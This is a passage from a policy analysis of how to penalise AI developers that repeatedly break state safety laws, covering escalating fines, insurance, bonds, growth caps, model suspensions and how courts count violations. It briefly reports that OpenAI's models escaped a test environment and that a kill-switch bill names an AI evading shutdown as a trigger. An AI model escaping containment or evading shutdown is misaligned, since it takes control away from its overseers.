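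The problem is milder when a firm can escape the penalty by being careful. Suppose a firm can pay at most $10 billion, an accident would do $50 billion of damage, and a $900 million safety programme would cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 2 percent. The programme would prevent $4 billion of expected damage, far more than it costs. If the firm must pay for any accident, the programme saves it only 8 percent of $10 billion, or $800 million, so it doesn't buy the programme. If it must pay only when it has been careless, the programme removes its 10 percent risk of losing $10 billion. That is worth $1 billion to the firm, so it buys the programme.

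The AI laws work in the second way, because a developer that publishes its framework and follows it owes no fine. A developer's limited ability to pay is therefore a smaller problem for these fines than for a rule that charges a company for all the harm it causes.

### Could AI developers pay $20 billion?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether frontier developers could bear a sudden liability of $20 billion. That figure is roughly the most insurance any company seems able to buy, not an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost.

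Trout found it extremely unlikely that the bill would bankrupt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, each of which had hundreds of billions of dollars in assets and in yearly revenue. Bankruptcy was entirely plausible for many start-ups. They mostly owned algorithms, brands and their staff's knowledge, which are hard to sell after a collapse. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money, and OpenAI's case was unclear.

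Those judgements are based on finances from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By December 2026 it was trading at $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

| Developer | Trout's judgement in 2025 | Latest valuation | $20 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Could pay | Low trillions each (2025) | About 1% |
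| xAI | Could probably pay | $1.77 trillion for its parent, SpaceX (June 2026) | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Might be able to raise the money | $1.4 trillion (December 2026) | 1.4% |
| OpenAI | Unclear | $1.25 trillion (sought in December 2026) | 1.6% |
| Mistral | Likely judgment-proof | About $6 billion (2025) | Over 300% |

Valuations this high suggest that all the leading American developers could now pay $20 billion, though from different sources. Alphabet could pay it from about six weeks of operating profit. In 2025, Trout thought xAI was fairly safe because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and a supercomputer that might be worth billions. xAI's parent, SpaceX, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

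Anthropic has no parent company, but it has cash from its November share sale, which raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News and more than $100 billion according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its operations also brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic has promised to buy $518 billion of computing power and largely cannot cancel, according to Dina. If its revenue fell sharply, its computing suppliers would compete with the state and any victims for whatever money was left.

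OpenAI depends much more on new investment. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company will burn another $40 billion in 2027. A $20 billion bill would equal more than five months of this year's cash burn. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes new money arriving in November, but in December the company was still struggling to close a $20 billion round. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies.

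Investors would pay a $20 billion bill to save a business they believed was worth $1.25 trillion. But they might refuse if the disaster that led to the bill also convinced them the business had no future. This is why Trout expects start-ups to be either very judgment-proof or not at all, with little in between.

### Small fines and enormous damages

One complaint about penalties for AI developers is that the fines are trivial for companies this rich. Another is that no company could pay for a catastrophe. These complaints sound alike but need different remedies.

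Escalating fines can address the first complaint. A $3 million fine is about 0.0002 percent of OpenAI's valuation, so legislators could raise it enormously before the company had trouble paying. Any leading developer could pay even the ninth fine in the doubling schedule, $256 million.

The second complaint concerns much larger sums. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that killed a million people, and courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. Anthropic's entire market value would cover 14 percent of that. A larger fine would be pointless, since the victims' claims alone would take everything the company had.

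A fine can still help if it comes before the harm. Suppose a $5 million evaluation reduces the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a million. The evaluation prevents $10 million of expected damage, but a company worth $1.4 trillion would save only $1.4 million in expected losses, so it skips the evaluation. Now suppose the law requires the evaluation, and a company that skips it has a 10 percent chance of being fined $40 million. The expected fine adds $4 million, which raises the expected cost of skipping to $5.4 million, so the company runs the evaluation. Under California's $1 million cap, the expected fine would add only $100,000, too little to change the company's decision.

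Shavell lists this kind of direct regulation among the remedies for judgment-proof companies, with two limits. How well it works depends on which rules the regulator chooses, and the state AI laws mostly leave that choice to the developers. It also doesn't make companies pay for the risk that remains after they have followed every rule, so a developer could file every report on time and still release a model whose dangers outweigh its benefits.

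### When a company fears for its survival

In Shavell's model, a firm can lose only what it owns today. Evans and Gilpatric (2017), whose work Trout summarises, point out that the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. The prospect of losing those profits can make the firm much more careful, or less careful if it is more likely to fail for ordinary business reasons.

A firm might have $10 billion of assets and future profits worth $30 billion. A $1 billion precaution would cut its chance of a ruinous accident from 5 to 2 percent. If the firm counts only its assets, the precaution reduces its expected loss by 3 percent of $10 billion, or $300 million, so the firm won't spend the $1 billion. If it also counts its future profits, the reduction is 3 percent of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion, and the firm takes the precaution.

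But suppose the firm is short of cash, and spending $1 billion on safety raises its chance of running out of money by 4 percentage points. The added risk of losing its future profits costs the firm another $1.2 billion on average, so it doesn't spend the money. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm in this position can take even less care than Shavell's model predicts.

Evidence from polluters suggests that firms pollute more when they are short of money. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, studied about 350 American firms that eventually declared bankruptcy. The rate at which they released water pollutants beyond their permits rose by 50 percent as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level after they filed. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that firms have more spills when their cash flow is low. Spills also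 rose after financial shocks and fell after windfalls, which makes it more likely that a shortage of money was the cause.

Beard (1990) shows that, in theory, a firm at risk of bankruptcy may instead take too much care, because the money it spends on precautions might otherwise go to victims. Trout notes that this effect matters less when accidents are rare, so it gives little reason to expect enough care against catastrophes.

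OpenAI looks more like the cash-short firm, and Anthropic somewhat less so. Trout thinks that for many start-ups, falling behind competitors is a more pressing threat than a rare disaster. A developer that must impress investors every few months could rationally decide that delaying a launch is more dangerous to it than skipping a test.

This complicates the case for escalation. A very large cash fine gives a struggling developer a reason to avoid the next violation, but it also takes money the developer might have spent on safety staff and pushes it closer to the position in which the firms Ohlrogge studied polluted most. The state would do better to impose a fine large enough to deter violations early, while the developer can still afford to respond, than to let fines climb until they threaten its survival.

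### The expectation of rescue

A developer may also expect the government to save it. Suppose the $10 billion firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the government would protect its owners after a disaster. It then treats any penalty above $10 billion as a $5 billion one.

Trout sets out two conditions for a government rescue. The disaster must be big enough to force an emergency response, and the government must see the industry as vital to the economy or national security. The first already holds for the risks that experts warn about, and the second becomes more likely as governments depend more on AI. Besides bailing out a bankrupt developer, the government could pay to contain the damage, compensate victims itself, or offer the developer cheap loans and new contracts.

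A disaster could equally turn the government against the industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years. Trout also looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found little sign that the companies avoided paying for it, though they relied on the government's emergency services at first. A developer would be unwise to count on a rescue, but its executives may be optimistic enough to do so.

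The state can rescue a company from a fine by not charging it the full amount. A judge who thinks a fine would close a company that hospitals and the armed forces rely on will probably reduce the fine, much as the appeals court capped the fines on Yonkers. Developers can foresee this, so the largest fines in a steep schedule may deter less than their size suggests, even if the company could just about pay them.

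### Putting more money at stake

Compulsory insurance is the most discussed remedy. A company that buys a policy pays for the risk every year, even if the disaster never happens. If the chance of a $20 billion claim is 1 percent a year, a fair premium is $200 million. If better testing halves that chance, and the insurer can tell, the premium falls by $100 million. The law has to require the policy because judgment-proof companies gain little by buying one. For a firm worth $10 billion, four-fifths of the premium on a $50 billion policy would cover damages the firm could never have paid itself.

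How well compulsory insurance works depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell describes an electric utility with $200 million of its own money and a compulsory $1 billion policy on a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't see how well the utility trains its staff, the utility might train them less than it would have without the policy, because its own $200 million is no longer at risk. An AI developer's insurer could check whether the developer had run a promised evaluation, but would find it much harder to tell whether the evaluation was any good.

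There is some evidence that requirements like this work. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes research by the economist Judson Boomhower on oil and gas companies that took more risks because bankruptcy protected them from the full cost. Trout cites this research as evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

But Trout doubts that insurance would do much about judgment-proofness in the largest developers, since $20 billion of cover is small next to what they already have. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which makes the concession more persuasive. Trout still favours requiring insurance, for other reasons. A specialised insurer that covered several developers for catastrophes could set minimum safety standards, pay for research that none of them would fund alone, and be less overconfident than they are. Trout would bar developers from using an insurer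 they own. These benefits are plausible but far from certain, and Trout acknowledges that American nuclear operators already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979.

Insurance would also be a poor way to collect fines. If an insurer paid the developer's fine, the developer would have less reason to comply, so a law that required insurance should limit the coverage to damages.

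A bond suits fines better. Before releasing a model, the developer deposits money with the state or has a bank guarantee the amount, and it forfeits some of the money after a violation. A $1 billion bond would cover the largest fine needed to deter a one-week early release if the chance of sanction were 10 percent. The state would not have to pursue the developer's assets around the world, as the Russian broadcasters did with Google's.

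The objection to a bond is that it shuts out smaller companies. If capital costs 10 percent a year, a $1 billion deposit costs $100 million annually, a fifth of the revenue of a developer at the $500 million threshold. Shavell makes the same point about a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected damage of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million excludes people who could easily pay for the risk they create. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) extends this objection to compulsory insurance.

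Evans and Gilpatric prefer minimum asset requirements to insurance for firms in financial trouble. Trout replies that such a requirement brings a firm closer to closure, which seems right unless its owners put in new money. A bond in proportion to revenue would reduce the problem for small developers. No bond would solve the problem of catastrophes, since even a $20 billion deposit would use up the entire funding round that OpenAI is trying to close.

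Making parent companies liable costs less, because nobody has to set money aside. In the United States, a parent generally doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts, so a corporate group could put its riskiest AI work in a subsidiary with few assets. Parents seem to respond to this protection. When a Supreme Court decision strengthened it for the parents of some polluting subsidiaries, those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5.9 percent.

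The remedy would reach Alphabet and SpaceX but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which have investors and lenders instead of a parent. A legislature could extend liability to lenders. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, studied a 2008 court ruling that exposed the creditors of some companies to the cost of certain pollution. The ruling gave those creditors a reason to press struggling firms to pollute less, but it also made borrowing more expensive. The extra cost could leave a developer that already finds it hard to borrow short of cash, and a shortage of cash makes firms careless.

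A court could also take the fine in shares, as the law professor John Coffee proposed in 1981. The company issues new shares to a public fund, so existing shareholders own a smaller part of it, but no cash leaves the business. At OpenAI's current valuation, a $20 billion fine would give the fund 1.6 percent of the company. OpenAI could pay that immediately without laying anyone off, whereas a cash fine of the same size would use up its new funding. This is probably the best way to impose a large fine on a struggling developer without making it less careful.

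The state would then own part of a company that it regulates, and would profit if a rushed release succeeded. An independent fund that had to sell the shares quickly would mostly avoid this conflict of interest. Shares are harder to value while a company is private. Dina reports that two investors thought OpenAI might have to list its shares below $1.25 trillion, in which case a fund that had accepted shares at that valuation would have received too few. Shares also wouldn't help after a catastrophe, because they would lose most of their value just when the victims needed the money.

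## What can follow when fines no longer work?

When fines stop working, a government can restrict the company itself, for example by freezing its growth, making it sell a business or withdraw a product, or banning its managers from the industry. The European Commission can already order an AI model off the market, and a bill in Congress would give the US government a similar power, but neither power depends on how often the developer has broken the rules. Developers may doubt that a government would shut down a popular model, because that would hurt the model's users too. A smaller measure, such as delaying the developer's next release, would probably deter more.

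### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of escalation beyond fines. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, a regulator tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks fines, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates. The pyramid narrows towards the top because most cases should end near the bottom.

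The top step matters even if the regulator almost never uses it. A company that treats fines as a cost of doing business will still respond to a warning if it expects to lose its licence for ignoring it. The middle steps matter too, because a regulator that can only close companies down cannot credibly threaten them over ordinary violations. Ayres and Braithwaite thought it politically impossible to use such a drastic penalty except in extraordinary cases.

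The three state AI laws provide no sanction more severe than fines. No state licenses frontier developers, so an attorney general has no licence to suspend.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black set out several objections to the enforcement pyramid in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). When a violation could cause a catastrophe, starting with persuasion is too risky. Companies that break rules because they don't understand them need help more than heavier penalties. Returning to persuasion is hard after a punishment has damaged the relationship. Escalation also takes time, and an AI developer may have replaced the model in question before the regulator reaches the third step.

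Most of the evidence for the pyramid concerns its lower steps. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found in 1994 that Australian nursing homes complied better after visits from inspectors who disapproved of violations but treated managers with respect, and worse after visits from inspectors who stigmatised them. Support for the middle steps comes from the American air pollution system, which combines heavier fines with closer inspection. There is much less evidence about the top steps, because regulators seldom use them against large companies.

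### Wells Fargo's growth cap

The bank Wells Fargo is one large company that did face a penalty near the top. In 2016 the public learned that it had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and other scandals followed. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred it from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it had held at the end of 2017.

The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the bank had pursued growth without managing the risks, so its board did not learn of serious failures. The Federal Reserve capped the bank's size, which stopped the growth it had prioritized. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, so customers kept their accounts. It also agreed to replace four directors within the year.

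Almost everyone underestimated the penalty. Wells Fargo expected it to cut that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). Its executives thought they could meet the conditions in about a year. In the following months, more analysts upgraded the bank than downgraded it.

The cap lasted more than seven years. Levitt (2025), in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, puts Wells Fargo's lost profit at about $36 billion, seven times the penalty Facebook paid in 2019. The estimate assumes the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as its main rivals and earned its usual profit margin on the extra business. It may be too high, because a bank with this many scandals might have lost customers anyway. Still, *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025) found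 that other large US banks' assets grew by 18.5 to 141.8 percent over the period, while Wells Fargo's barely changed.

The bank spent those years looking for gaps in thousands of procedures. At one branch, a manager had found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a closet. The bank hired thousands of people to oversee risk, and internal panels scored each repair from 1 to 100. The bank and the Federal Reserve also took months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" the changes.

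The Federal Reserve announced on June 3, 2025, that it had ended the cap on Wells Fargo's asset growth after an outside review and its own assessment (*Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction*, 2025). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The cap clearly got the bank's attention, but it did not make the bank's conduct exemplary. A June 2025 letter from the House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists other penalties, including a $35 million Securities and Exchange Commission fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. Nobody can say whether fines and close supervision alone would have achieved as much.

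An earlier, narrower restriction worked faster. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its plan for being wound down in a crisis, and the Federal Reserve barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up new international units. The bank submitted a new plan within months and won approval. Rewriting one plan is much easier than reforming a company of more than 200,000 people. Similarly, an AI developer would find it much easier to publish a missing report than to fix its safety culture.

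The cap seems to have frightened other banks, but only after they saw how long it lasted. In October 2024, Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer when an analyst asked whether the bank was under a secret cap, and its shares fell 5 percent before she denied it. A new kind of sanction may therefore deter very little until a regulator has used it.

### Repeat offences under the Digital Markets Act

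The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets out in advance when a technology company's record of violations will lead to something worse than a fine. It bars "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers, from practices such as ranking their own services above competitors'.

Under the law's text on EUR-Lex, the European Commission can normally fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The cap rises to 20 percent if the gatekeeper commits the same or a similar breach on the same service within eight years of an earlier decision against it. A company could therefore face the higher cap for breaking the ranking rule twice on its search engine, but not for breaking that rule on its search engine and a payment rule in its app store.

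The count of violations that can lead to structural remedies is broader. According to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 16 - 19)*, a reproduction of the legal text, three decisions within eight years amount to systematic non-compliance, even if they concern different services. The Commission can then open an investigation. If it finds that the company has also kept or strengthened its market position, it can impose any behavioural or structural remedy that is proportionate and necessary, such as selling part of the business. It can also temporarily ban the company from buying other companies in the affected areas.

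The Commission issued its first two decisions in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million, as Steptoe's *The Commission's First Noncompliance Decisions Under The DMA* (2025) reports, and Meta €200 million. In July 2026 it fined Google €460 million over search rankings and €430 million over its app store, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). It did not apply the 20 percent cap or order a structural remedy in any of the four cases. But Google now has two decisions against it, and a third would bring it to the required number if the Commission opened its investigation before late July 2034, when the first two become too old to count.

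The fines have stayed far below even the first cap. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 10 percent of turnover is more than €30 billion, so the two fines together came to less than 3 percent of the maximum for a single fine. The Commission may have been cautious for political reasons, since Washington was preparing new tariffs at the time, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

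The process is also slow. The law sets a target of 12 months for each case, but the Google cases took 28. Three consecutive cases of that length would take seven years, and the investigation into remedies would add 12 to 18 months. The Commission can shorten this by running cases at the same time, as it did with Google. Even so, an AI developer could release many models before reaching the final step of a similar scheme.

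### Powers to restrict an AI model

The Commission's powers over AI also get stronger in steps. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, then request changes (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). These requests can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

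A company that refuses such a request risks a fine under the AI Act's 3 percent cap. A developer that had decided to ignore fines could therefore ignore a recall too, although it would be openly defying the Commission in a market of 450 million people. A recall also cannot retrieve a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.

Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" as a first step, so it is unlikely to start with a recall. If a developer offers commitments during a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. Christoph argues that large online platforms took an earlier EU law more seriously after the Commission opened formal proceedings, requested information and published preliminary findings, even though the proceedings led to no fines in the first year. But Christoph warns that the AI Office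 has too few staff and that few outsiders are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is still in committee in the House of Representatives.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provisional order | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Developer's request for a hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the order |
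| Secretary's decision after the hearing | Within 30 days of the request |
| Final order | Lapses after 90 days; the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on a new finding |
| Lawsuit against a final order | The court must set a schedule within 10 days |
| Appeal | Within 30 days of the court's judgment |

The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Each order must state what would end it, which could avoid the kind of argument Wells Fargo had with the Federal Reserve.

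A developer generally can't go to court until the order is final, unless it claims the law itself is unconstitutional. A mistaken order could keep a model off the market for 45 days before a judge reviewed the order. If it covered all the products of a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the developer would lose about $6 billion in sales.

A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says developers would also have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems. Possible triggers include an AI that evades shutdown, at least 10 deaths, and at least $100 million in damage.

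All these powers respond to danger or to a failure to comply, regardless of the developer's record. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could suspend a model only if the model itself was an imminent danger, whether its developer had no earlier violations or had filed ten reports late. This makes sense for an emergency power, but a developer that keeps paying its fines has no reason to expect a suspension next.

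### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has already used a law written for other purposes to make a developer withdraw its best models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone the same day.

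The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and shared by other models. The Commerce Department did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the likely legal basis. The department had regularly used that law for private letters about semiconductor shipments to China, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reports that an official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

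The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. At the same time, and perhaps in return, the company promised to let the government test new frontier models before release.

The episode shows that a government can get a leading model withdrawn within a day. But it was not a penalty for repeated violations, and the government did not publicly accuse Anthropic of breaking any safety law. A secret order with no published reasons would also be a poor sanction for repeat offenders, because other developers couldn't tell what conduct to avoid.

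The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a single procedure, which would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

### Executives, monitors and public contracts

A government can also put pressure on a company without touching its products.

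**Penalties on executives** fall on the people who decide whether to comply. If the chance of sanction were 10 percent, it would take a personal fine of more than $5 million to deter a manager who stands to gain a $500,000 bonus from an early launch. Many managers couldn't pay that, and the company might reimburse those who could. A ban from the industry is harder to reimburse. Someone who earns $3 million a year would lose $6 million in pay during a two-year ban and might not be able to resume their career afterward.

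The Federal Reserve wrote to Wells Fargo's former chief executive, John Stumpf, and a former lead director to criticise their performance. Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* notes that the bank also had to help investigators question current and former staff. In 2020 another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Stumpf $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. The FRONTIER Act would go further by allowing up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order or directs others to.

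The main difficulty in prosecuting individuals is proving who decided what. A launch involves many people, and a company can arrange for a junior compliance officer to sign the documents. Fear of prosecution may also stop employees from writing down their concerns, or keep good people out of safety jobs. These problems are smaller when the law requires a named senior executive to certify one specific fact, such as that the company ran a promised test.

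**Outside monitors** mainly increase the chance of catching the next violation. If a monitor raised that chance from 10 to 50 percent, the fine needed to deter an early release would fall by four-fifths. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed reviewers, who would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Because this requirement would apply to all of the largest developers, a state that wanted to single out repeat offenders would have to require something more of them, such as a reviewer who attended launch meetings.

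A monitor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and a monitor from outside the field may confirm that a test took place without noticing that it was useless. The state could reduce the first problem by choosing the monitor itself and billing the developer, but the second is harder to fix because qualified evaluators are scarce.

**Exclusion from public contracts** ends a developer's government sales and may reduce private customers' trust. It is quick because an agency can stop buying without first winning a lawsuit. US procurement rules treat exclusion as a way to protect the government, not as a punishment, and normally limit it to three years. Exclusion has little effect on a developer that sells little to the government, and it may deprive agencies of the best tool for their work.

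An agency can also exclude a developer for reasons unrelated to safety violations. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Whatever the merits of that dispute, developers could conclude that exclusion punishes disagreement with the government. A law on repeat violations would need to require a court's finding before an agency could exclude a developer.

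### Would a government suspend a model that people depend on?

A threat to suspend a developer deters only if the developer believes it. If c is the chance that the government would carry out the suspension after proving a violation, and S is what the developer would lose, the condition for compliance becomes

b < p × (F + c × S)

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 30-day suspension of all its models would cost about $4.1 billion in sales. At the profit margins used earlier, 15 to 50 cents on each dollar, S is about $0.6 billion to $2.1 billion. Suppose the probability of sanction, p, is 10 percent. If the developer sees only a 1 percent chance that the government would carry out the suspension, the threat adds at most $2.1 million to the expected penalty, less than the $6 million to $100 million the developer might gain by releasing a model a week early. If it puts the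 chance at 50 percent, the threat adds $31 million to $103 million, which would deter many early releases.

Regulators are probably less likely to suspend a developer's model as the developer grows. A small company's suspension would affect few customers, but a leading company's could interrupt hospitals, banks and the government's own offices. Wells Fargo benefited from similar dependence during the pandemic, when the government was using banks to pass emergency loans to small businesses. The bank calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of these loans before reaching the Federal Reserve's cap on its assets. The Federal Reserve soon relaxed the cap for those loans, but too late for many customers. Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million by the time the programme's first $349 billion ran out.

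The 2026 export controls followed a similar course. Before lifting them completely, the government let the users it considered most important, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, use Mythos again. The controls also covered only two models, so other customers could presumably use Anthropic's older ones. The case is therefore weak evidence that a government would suspend everything a developer sells.

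In both cases, though, the government kept most of the restriction in place after making an exception. This suggests lawmakers should plan exceptions from the start. The FRONTIER Act already allows orders that cover only certain users, uses or ways of accessing a model, so the Secretary could stop the public from using a model while hospitals kept access. Agencies could also make the threat of suspension more believable by keeping contracts with at least two developers and practising the switch between them.

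### Smaller restrictions

Several narrower measures would hurt the developer while sparing most of the people who already rely on its models.

| Measure | What the developer loses | Who else bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend all its models | All sales | Every customer | The government may not dare to do it |
| Bar new customers | Growth | Companies that wanted to switch to it | Existing customers can still buy more |
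| Limit a model to vetted partners | Most of that model's sales | Smaller customers | Favours large companies |
| Cap the computing power of its next training run | The ability to build much larger models | Few people at first | Better algorithms can make up the difference |
| Delay its next release | Its lead over rivals | Customers waiting for the new model | The developer can still use the model internally |

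The US government has already tried something close to the third measure. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, although this too was a security precaution and not a penalty.

Delaying the next release seems the best fit for a developer that skips safety tests to launch early. It takes away what the developer gained from the violation, and nobody loses a tool they already use. It also avoids the need to estimate the gain in dollars. If a week's delay costs the developer about as much as a week's head start earns it, the delay needed is

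weeks gained ÷ p

To offset the gain from launching one week early, a delay penalty would need to last two weeks if the developer had a 50 percent chance of receiving it, or ten weeks if the chance were 10 percent. A legislature could write that rule without knowing whether a week is worth $6 million or $100 million.

The estimate is less reliable if the next model is much less important than the one released early. A developer could serve its delay on a minor update, so the law would have to apply the delay to the next major model. It would also have to restrict internal use of that model, because a developer that can use a finished model to build its successor loses less by waiting. A long delay would also help the developer's rivals, including any that are even less careful.

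An automatic rule would make the threat more believable. For example, a statute could delay a repeat offender's next major release by 30 days unless the governor published a reason to waive the delay. Officials would no longer need the courage to impose it, and a governor who wanted to spare the company would have to defend that decision in public.

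## What counts as a repeat violation, and how might developers avoid being counted?

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. Under New York's step schedule, the maximum penalty for the same conduct could range from $1 million to $34 million, depending on how a court counts violations. Developers can lower their count by hiding violations, making vaguer promises or fighting the first case. A higher penalty for repeat violations gives them more reason to do so.

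### The allegation against OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI published its safety framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI grades a model's abilities in three "risk tiers". In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

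According to Forlini, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a tier. It did assess them under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the older document has no assessment for loss of control. That gap stands out because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July.

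OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work and the newer document as an explanation of how that work meets particular legal requirements.

The newer framework's wording gives OpenAI a better defence than the allegation suggests. OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but doesn't expressly promise to publish the tier. It also says it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a model's remaining risk, so a court would want to know whether it did. If OpenAI did the review but kept the results private, the dispute is about publication. If it didn't do the review, it probably broke its own framework.

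California has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company around the end of September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), and on November 16 he sued over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. If the state wins on those two grounds, OpenAI will still have no SB 53 violation on its record.

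### One set of facts, several prices

A court that accepted the Midas Project's account could count the violations in several ways. It might find one continuing violation, because OpenAI seems to have made a single, lasting choice not to use the tiers. It might find three, one for each release, because SB 53 requires a report for each new model. Or it might count every missing tier. Nine would then be a more accurate total than twelve, because OpenAI's framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, which leaves three per release instead of four.

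| What the court counts | Violations | Flat cap of $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for every later violation | $1 million, then $3 million only after an earlier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuing failure | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each release | 3 | $3 million | $7 million | $3 million |
| Each missing tier, three categories | 9 | $9 million | $25 million | $9 million |
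| Each missing tier, four categories | 12 | $12 million | $34 million | $12 million |

How a court counts violations affects the total fine more than the higher penalty for repeat violations does. Counting twelve violations instead of one multiplies a flat penalty by twelve, while the higher repeat penalty never quite triples the total. A California court that counted tiers could fine OpenAI more than a New York court that counted releases, even though New York's law looks tougher on repeat offenders.

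This happened in California under its unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted roughly 240,000 violations, many of them individual leaflets and other marketing materials.

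Counting releases seems best for the AI laws. Counting tiers would punish a developer for being specific, since a company that lumped all its risks into one category would face three violations where OpenAI would face twelve. When counting releases, the court can still treat four missing assessments as more severe than one. Counting a continuing failure only once would be too lenient, because the next ten bad releases after the first would add no violations.

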